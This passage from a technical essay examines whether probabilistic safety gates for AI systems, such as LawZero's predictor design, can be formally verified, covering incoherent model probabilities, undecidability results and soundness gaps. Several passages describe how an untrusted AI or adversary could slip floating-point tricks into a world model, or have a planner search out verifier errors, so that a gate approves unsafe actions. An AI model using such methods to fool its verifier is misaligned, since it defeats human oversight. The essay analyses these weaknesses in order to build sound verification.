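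The graph also gives answers about interventions, which a safety gate needs because it must predict what will happen if the system acts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives an example with 500 batteries from two production lines. Of the batteries that technicians charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mainly on the newer line, whose batteries last longer anyway. To find the effect of charging every battery slowly, we replace the mechanism that chose the charging method and leave the rest alone. The older line made 44.2% of the batteries, and 20.4% of its slowly charged ones kept their capacity. For the newer line, the figures are 55.8% and 78.1%. The answer is

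$$0.442 \times 0.204 + 0.558 \times 0.781 = 0.526.$$

This is right only if the production line is the only factor that influenced both the charging method and the outcome. Data alone may not be enough to answer such questions. Bengio and colleagues note that no data could show whether a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds or the reverse. Their framework also assumes that every future event follows a mechanism already at work in the past.

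In that framework, a theory is a program that returns the mechanism for any variable, so theories are modular, but the network that answers questions is not. Its layers do not correspond to brakes, floors or pedestrians, so an engineer cannot isolate the part for braking and test it. Accounting for new tyres requires adding a statement to the context or training the network again, and either may change answers unrelated to tyres.

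### Answers that contradict one another

A neural predictor's answers also need not obey the laws of probability. Its architecture allows $Q(A \text{ and } B)$ to exceed $Q(A)$, and the predicted risk for a fleet to exceed the sum of the predicted risks for its carts, so even the union bound can fail.

Recent models rarely make the most obvious mistake, rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five language models never did this in English, and the other two did it on 5% and 10% of items. But all five reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of dose-response comparisons, where more of a cause should make its effect more likely.

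In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor who staked a third of a unit on each of the three events, buying the separate ranges and selling the combined one, would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did. The answers could be made consistent by changing each one by no more than the amount of this profit, but a smaller limit would not be enough.

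Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the profit rose when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant remarks could raise it tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little because 95% of them were identical. Asking about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence, but a verifier can't put every question that a long proof might need into one prompt.

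Potash tested something closer to Bengio's design, in which the predictor can answer directly or by averaging over latent statements. The two routes should agree:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

Seven models read short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and answered each part of the formula in a separate session. GPT-6.1 Sol's two routes differed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other five models had larger gaps. Four of the seven had gaps that persisted when the questions were reworded, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. These gaps varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

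On one battery question, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 got every mechanism right but gave the rate in the records, although the question asked about an intervention. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, but its own figures implied 0.605. A program that computed the answer from the graph could not make this mistake.

### Training for consistency

None of these models had the training that LawZero proposes. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that penalises inconsistent probabilities among latent statements. In the earlier wet-floor example, the predictor's answers about the floor implied a collision probability of 0.0028. If it answered 0.0005 when asked directly for the collision probability, this objective would push the two values closer together.

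Such training will probably help, but fixing one kind of inconsistency can worsen another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports repeatedly adjusting the answers of an older model, GPT-4o mini, so that the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to one. Four rounds cut failures on this check from 43% to 9%. Failures on paraphrased questions first rose from 27% to 36%, then fell to 17%.

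Consistency also does not guarantee correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. Inconsistency is more informative, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. In Potash's tests, direct answers with large gaps had roughly two to five times the error of those with small gaps. A gate could therefore treat a large gap as a reason to block an action, but a small gap would be a poor reason to approve one.

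### Why a small average is not enough

A proof may combine thousands of answers, and one bad answer can invalidate it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The average error is 0.0001, but if the mistakes are independent, a proof that uses 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong answer. DeepSeek's errors followed a milder form of this pattern, with nearly exact agreement on most items and persistent gaps on a few. A planner that searches for plans the verifier will approve will tend to find such exceptions.

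Bengio and colleagues expect overconfident answers to become rare on the questions the predictor is asked in use, but they acknowledge that some may remain after any finite amount of training. A proof requires every answer it uses to be within a known margin of the truth.

Small errors can grow when estimates are combined. If each of 20 estimates of a cart's risk is too low by 0.001, the total is too low by 0.02, a quarter of the union bound. Division can amplify errors more. Suppose fog has a probability of 0.002, and fog together with a collision has a probability of 0.0011, so the chance of a collision in fog is 0.55. If the predictor gives 0.0001 for the joint event, an error of only 0.001, the calculated chance falls to 0.05. A small error can also make a false premise of an assume-guarantee rule appear true. If the sender's true collision probability is 0.101 but the predictor reports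 0.099, the first premise is false and the rule no longer guarantees anything.

A verifier could instead replace the answers with the nearest consistent set, which linear programming can find. But the general calculation has one unknown for each possible combination of true and false statements, and 20 unrelated statements have about a million combinations. The nearest consistent set may also be far from the posterior.

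### Sampling whole theories

If the sampler instead outputs explicit theories, such as filled-in tables or causal graphs with their mechanisms, each theory defines a single probability distribution, so answers computed from it cannot contradict one another. The verifier can divide each theory into components and apply the union bound or assume-guarantee rules. If 1,000 sampled theories differ only in how the brakes work, a proof about the warehouse layout may hold for all of them.

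The average over a fixed list of theories is also consistent, but the verifier has to decompose each theory before averaging. Suppose all the carts have the same brakes, and there are two theories about them. The chance of going from near to collision is 0.1 under the first theory, which has probability 0.9, and 0.3 under the second, which has probability 0.1. The carts move independently within each theory but not in the average, because one cart's collision is evidence that every cart has bad brakes. The chance that two particular carts both collide within three steps is 25% higher than the square of their average risk. Sums don't have this problem, so the verifier can apply the union bound before or after averaging.

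The 2026 design does not sample whole theories. Its explainer can arrange latent statements in a chain or a graph. A program could check the arithmetic that connects them, but every probability in the graph still comes from the predictor.

Even with explicit theories, the sampling step remains unverified. Proofs about a thousand sampled warehouses can all be correct and still not cover a blind corner that appears in none of them.

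## Questions an algorithm can always answer

If a sampler outputs whole theories, the verifier has to analyse each one, and for some kinds of theory no algorithm can do this reliably. A class of questions is decidable if a single algorithm always halts with the right answer to any question in the class. The definition applies to classes because any single yes-or-no question has a trivial algorithm. Either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A verifier's class contains every question its modelling language can express about every model the language can describe. These questions also need definite meanings, which a formal semantics supplies.

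### Where the boundary lies

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for every" and "there is". The algorithm removes these phrases one at a time until only arithmetic with known numbers remains. For example, "there is an $x$ with $x^2 + bx + c = 0$" becomes $b^2 \ge 4c$. The earlier interval calculation answers a question of this kind, whether $ab(2-a) \le 0.02$ for every $a$ between 0.01 and 0.04 and every $b$ between 0.05 and 0.2. However, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that this kind of elimination can take doubly exponential time even for linear formulas.

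Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. Since $\sin(\pi x) = 0$ exactly when $x$ is a whole number, formulas with sines can express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. A model of a cart that turns corners is likely to contain sines.

A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", and quantities such as distance that change continuously within each mode. In general, no algorithm can decide whether such a system can reach a harmful state. A continuous quantity can store a whole number $n$ of any size, for instance as $2^{-n}$, and the switches between modes can act as the instructions of a computer program. Reaching the harmful state then corresponds to the program halting, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can predict this for every program. An algorithm can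 always decide whether a timed automaton can reach a harmful state, because its only continuous quantities are clocks that run at the same speed and that it can reset or compare with whole numbers. A clock's exact reading doesn't matter once it passes the largest of those numbers, and until then only the whole parts and the order of the fractional parts matter, so the algorithm has a finite number of cases to check.

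Some questions are undecidable even for a finite table. Suppose the cart has no sensors and follows a fixed list of commands, each with its own table of transition probabilities. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls such a system a probabilistic finite automaton. No algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether some list of commands leads to a given state with probability at least one half. The lists can be arbitrarily long, and the probabilities can encode the run of a computer program. A verifier can avoid the problem by analysing a cart that sees its state at every step, which makes the model an ordinary Markov decision process. That cart can still follow any fixed list of commands, so an upper bound on its risk also holds for the cart without sensors, though the bound may be too high.

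Deciding whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1 is harder than the ordinary halting problem. Suppose a program starts a counter at 1, repeatedly adds 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise subtracts 1, and stops when the counter reaches 0. With $p = 0.5$ it stops with probability 1, but with $p = 0.51$ it stops with a probability of only about 0.96. We can confirm that an ordinary program halts by running it until it does, but no finite run can confirm that a probabilistic program halts with probability 1, because the chance that it is still running has to fall below every positive number. Even for a single input, deciding this is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every possible input.

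Conditioning on data can also be impossible for an algorithm. For some pairs of random quantities, a program can sample both together, but no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other. In one construction, each digit of the observed value depends on only finitely many steps of another program, but the conditional distribution depends on whether that program ever halts. Real instruments avoid this problem because they report rounded values. A rounded value has positive probability, so the conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities. Bengio and colleagues similarly define their posterior only for conditions with positive prior probability.

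ARIA wants a language that can express probabilistic programs that may run forever, so some questions expressed in it will be undecidable. The gate can still be sound, because a verifier can return "unknown" when it runs out of time. The proof certificates that ARIA wants also help, because a certificate checker can always halt even if the search for a proof might not. For example, if $p = 0.4$ in the program above, the counter falls by 0.2 per step on average, and this short calculation proves that the program stops with probability 1. But in any sound proof system the designers choose, some programs that stop with probability 1 will have no proof that they do.

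### Answers with a tolerance

Gao and colleagues found an algorithm that always halts, even for formulas with sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations. Every variable must have a bounded range, and the user chooses a small tolerance $\delta$. The algorithm then reports either that the statement is true or that its $\delta$-strengthening, a slightly more demanding version, is false. For example, the $\delta$-strengthening of "the margin is greater than 0" is "the margin is greater than $\delta$".

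For example, a cart that travels at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$, which is at most 1 metre. If a person stands $D$ metres ahead, the cart is safe if $D - v^2/4 > 0$ for every speed from 0 to 2. With $\delta = 0.01$, the algorithm can give these answers:

| Distance to the person | Smallest margin | Permitted answers |
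|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m | "Safe" |
| 1.005 m | 0.005 m | Either |
| 0.99 m | −0.01 m | "Unsafe under a perturbation of size $\delta$" |

This formula is simple enough for Tarski's method, but the approach that uses a tolerance also works if the floor slopes and the formula contains a sine. Because the ranges are bounded and the functions are computable, the algorithm can calculate the smallest margin to within $\delta/2$. If its estimate is above $\delta/2$, the true margin must be positive, so the cart is safe. Otherwise the true margin is at most $\delta$, so the strengthened statement is false. An exact method that relied on estimates might never finish, because no estimate is precise enough to show that a margin of exactly 0 isn't positive. Gao and colleagues prove that the general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounded ranges or the tolerance is removed.

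This is still sound for safety because the gate opens only when the algorithm answers "safe", and that answer is exact. The tolerance affects only the other answer, which may stop a cart that is safe by less than a centimetre. Loosening the safety statement instead would be unsound, since a gate that accepted any margin above $-\delta$ could approve a cart when the person is only 0.995 metres away. But if the verifier searches for accidents, loosening is the cautious choice. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao and colleagues give a procedure for such searches that reports either that no solution exists or that one exists once the constraints are loosened by $\delta$. If the solutions are accidents, "no solution" is proof of safety.

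The tolerance has to suit the specification. If the ceiling on the probability of harm is one in a million, a tolerance of 0.01 is useless, because no probability can be 0.01 below the ceiling, so the algorithm could always answer "unsafe". Small tolerances usually require more computation. Even with a tolerance, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete when the formulas contain sines and exponentials. The solver dReal implements the method. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), it produces logical proofs of its answers, so the gate could check each proof instead of trusting the solver.

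### Neural networks

For a network that only computes weighted sums, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input violates a linear specification. With ReLUs, the same problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, because once someone lists which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, only a linear programme remains. But finding one is hard, because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$", and $1 - x$ computes "not $x$". The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, but the network can have an extra output,

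$$x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

which is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether the network can output 1 while all the extra outputs are zero is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which Bollig's notes describe as coNP-complete.

Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-complete problems lack fast algorithms. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long regarded this analogue as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

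Smooth activation functions lead to a different open problem. Bollig considers networks that use ReLU, the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, tanh, and a logarithmic activation that returns $\ln(1+z)$ for positive $z$. Specifications about these networks can also express logarithms, since for $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \ln(1+r) = \ln r.$$

Specifications that can express logarithms can also express exponentials, and then products, because $rs = e^{\ln r + \ln s}$ for positive numbers. An algorithm that settled every such specification would therefore settle every statement in Tarski's language extended with exponentials. According to Bollig, it was unknown in April 2026 whether such an algorithm exists. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. A safety gate can avoid the question, because $\delta$-decidability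 covers all these activation functions when the inputs are bounded.

Questions about networks that accept texts of any length can be undecidable even when the activations are simple. Recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time, can simulate the cart without sensors. Bollig uses this to show that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some text gets a score of at least one half.

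Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a transformer that classifies texts accepts at least one text. If accepting a text stands for violating the specification, this is the verifier's question. The answer depends on the arithmetic and the length of the text:

| Arithmetic | Text length | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Any | No |
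| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | No |
| Any computable arithmetic | Limited | Yes |
| Fixed number of bits | Any | Yes |

The undecidable cases combine attention to only the highest-scoring positions with position codes that allow some arithmetic. A text can then list the tiles in a pattern, and attention can check that neighbouring tiles match. Deciding whether a suitable pattern of any size exists is as hard as the halting problem. With a fixed number of bits, the position codes must repeat, which has much the same effect as limiting the length of the text.

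The decidable cases can still take impractically long. With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if the problem's size includes the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it includes only the number of digits in the limit. NEXPTIME problems can take exponential time even for a machine that always guesses correctly. With a fixed number of bits, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the position codes are arbitrary.

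Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that some questions about transformers whose attention selects a single position at each step are very hard to decide, even with fixed precision. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is equally hard, so a verifier may be unable to confirm that a compressed copy of a network behaves like the original.

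The difficulty arises because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can check a counter that runs to $2^{2^N}$, which is more than $10^{308}$ for $N = 10$. The shortest text that violates a specification may therefore be far too long for anyone to write. A gate can rule out such texts by limiting the length of its inputs, but the verifier still has to cover every input within the limit.

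### Real numbers and the program that runs

Rounding can make a proof about a full-precision network false for the program that runs. One reason is that rounding makes the answer depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which, in double precision with rounding downward, comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first.

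For example, a network could add $2^{53}$ to its estimate of the collision risk in one layer and subtract it in a later one. In real arithmetic this has no effect. In double precision, neighbouring numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so every estimate between 0 and 1 comes out as 0. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic could correctly prove that the network outputs a risk of at least 0.9 whenever someone stands in front of the cart, but the program would output 0.

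Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer, but an adversary could add one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that a verifier provides no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively. This matters if an untrusted AI supplies the world model.

The verifier also rounds in its own calculations. The tool described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its bounds are sound for the network over real numbers, but not necessarily for the deployed program. This rounding mode runs only on ordinary processors, and users can turn it off to save time.

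The verifier can cover the deployed program by modelling its exact operations and their order. Another option is to use a quantised network that computes with integers, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no number gets too large. A third is to prove a limit on total rounding error and require a safety margin larger than that limit. If the rounding error in the cart's stopping distance is at most 0.01 metres, a proof over the real numbers that the margin exceeds 0.01 metres also covers the program.

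### What the number refers to

Rounding also makes the deployed program finite. Bengio and colleagues' predictor accepts queries up to a fixed length, gives answers with a fixed number of bits and keeps no memory between queries. Once training has fixed its weights, it is a finite circuit, so an algorithm could decide any question about its outputs by trying every input, including the random bits if the explainer draws samples. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try.

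Suppose a verifier nevertheless proved that $Q(\text{"someone is harmed"} \mid x)$ stays below 0.001 for every context $x$ that describes the cart's aisle. The proof would be about a circuit that maps bit strings to numbers. None of its steps depends on what the words "someone is harmed" mean, so they would all still be valid if everyone started using those words to mean sunny weather.

The cart's table has a milder form of this problem, because "collision" is also a label that people have to connect with events in the warehouse. But in a more detailed explicit model, an engineer can define a collision as the set of states in which the distance between the cart and a person is zero. A verifier can then reason about that distance, and an auditor can measure it.

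In Bengio and colleagues' framework, each basic statement is the name of a yes-or-no variable. The logical operators have an exact meaning, so the formal negation of "someone was harmed" is true exactly when that statement is false. But the English sentence "nobody was harmed" names a separate variable. "The cart hit Anna" and "the cart struck Anna" also name two different variables, and no definition requires them to agree.

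LawZero answers that a statement's meaning must be "anchored by the broader pattern of contextualized evidence". The same words name both a possible fact and the content of people's claims about it, so the predictor must use one variable to help explain accident reports, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. An incorrect interpretation should fit some of this evidence badly or need a longer description, either of which lowers its posterior probability.

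This is a reasonable account of how a network could learn meanings, but it requires data on which the possible interpretations make different predictions. "Harm" and "recorded harm", from the earlier example, can predict the same data. Camera footage of unreported injuries would distinguish them. Without such evidence, the prior favors the interpretation with the shorter description, which may not be the intended one.

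The predictor is supposed to keep some weight on the intended interpretation unless the data rule it out. If the probability of harm is 0.004 under that interpretation and 0 under the other, equal weights give an answer of 0.002, and a gate with a ceiling of 0.001 stays closed. With only a tenth of the weight on the intended interpretation, the answer is 0.0004 and the gate opens.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the predictor will interpret statements adequately, given enough data and computation. They base this partly on the abilities of existing language models and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A verifier could in principle go further and prove that the predictor always gives two paraphrases nearly the same answer. But a predictor that consistently confused harm with reported harm would also pass that test.

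Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualisation so far exists only as a set of requirements. A program can easily check that every record is marked as either a fact or a communication act, but checking that the mark is right is much harder. They expect occasional errors and recommend checking data quality and abstaining when in doubt. They do not start the predictor from a pretrained language model, because their safety guarantees depend on training with contextualised data. The meanings therefore have to come from a dataset that nobody yet has a complete method for producing.

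The harmful event $H$ is likewise a sentence that the designers choose, with no mathematical definition. Bengio and colleagues say that identifying the right event, in a way that withstands optimisation pressure, would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", though they argue that $H$ need not be perfect for their purposes. For the cart, the designers could choose something measurable, such as "the contact sensor records a force above 50 newtons". Operators could then use the sensor's records to check whether the event occurred and compare the results with the predictor's estimates. But this definition would miss injuries the sensor does not detect, and it offers no way to define the damage a chatbot might do to someone's mental health.

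If a sampler outputs explicit theories, "collision" can have a formal meaning within each theory, as a set of that theory's states. But the theories may have different states, so someone has to identify the harmful ones in each. If a language model does this, the proof depends on an unverified translation from English.
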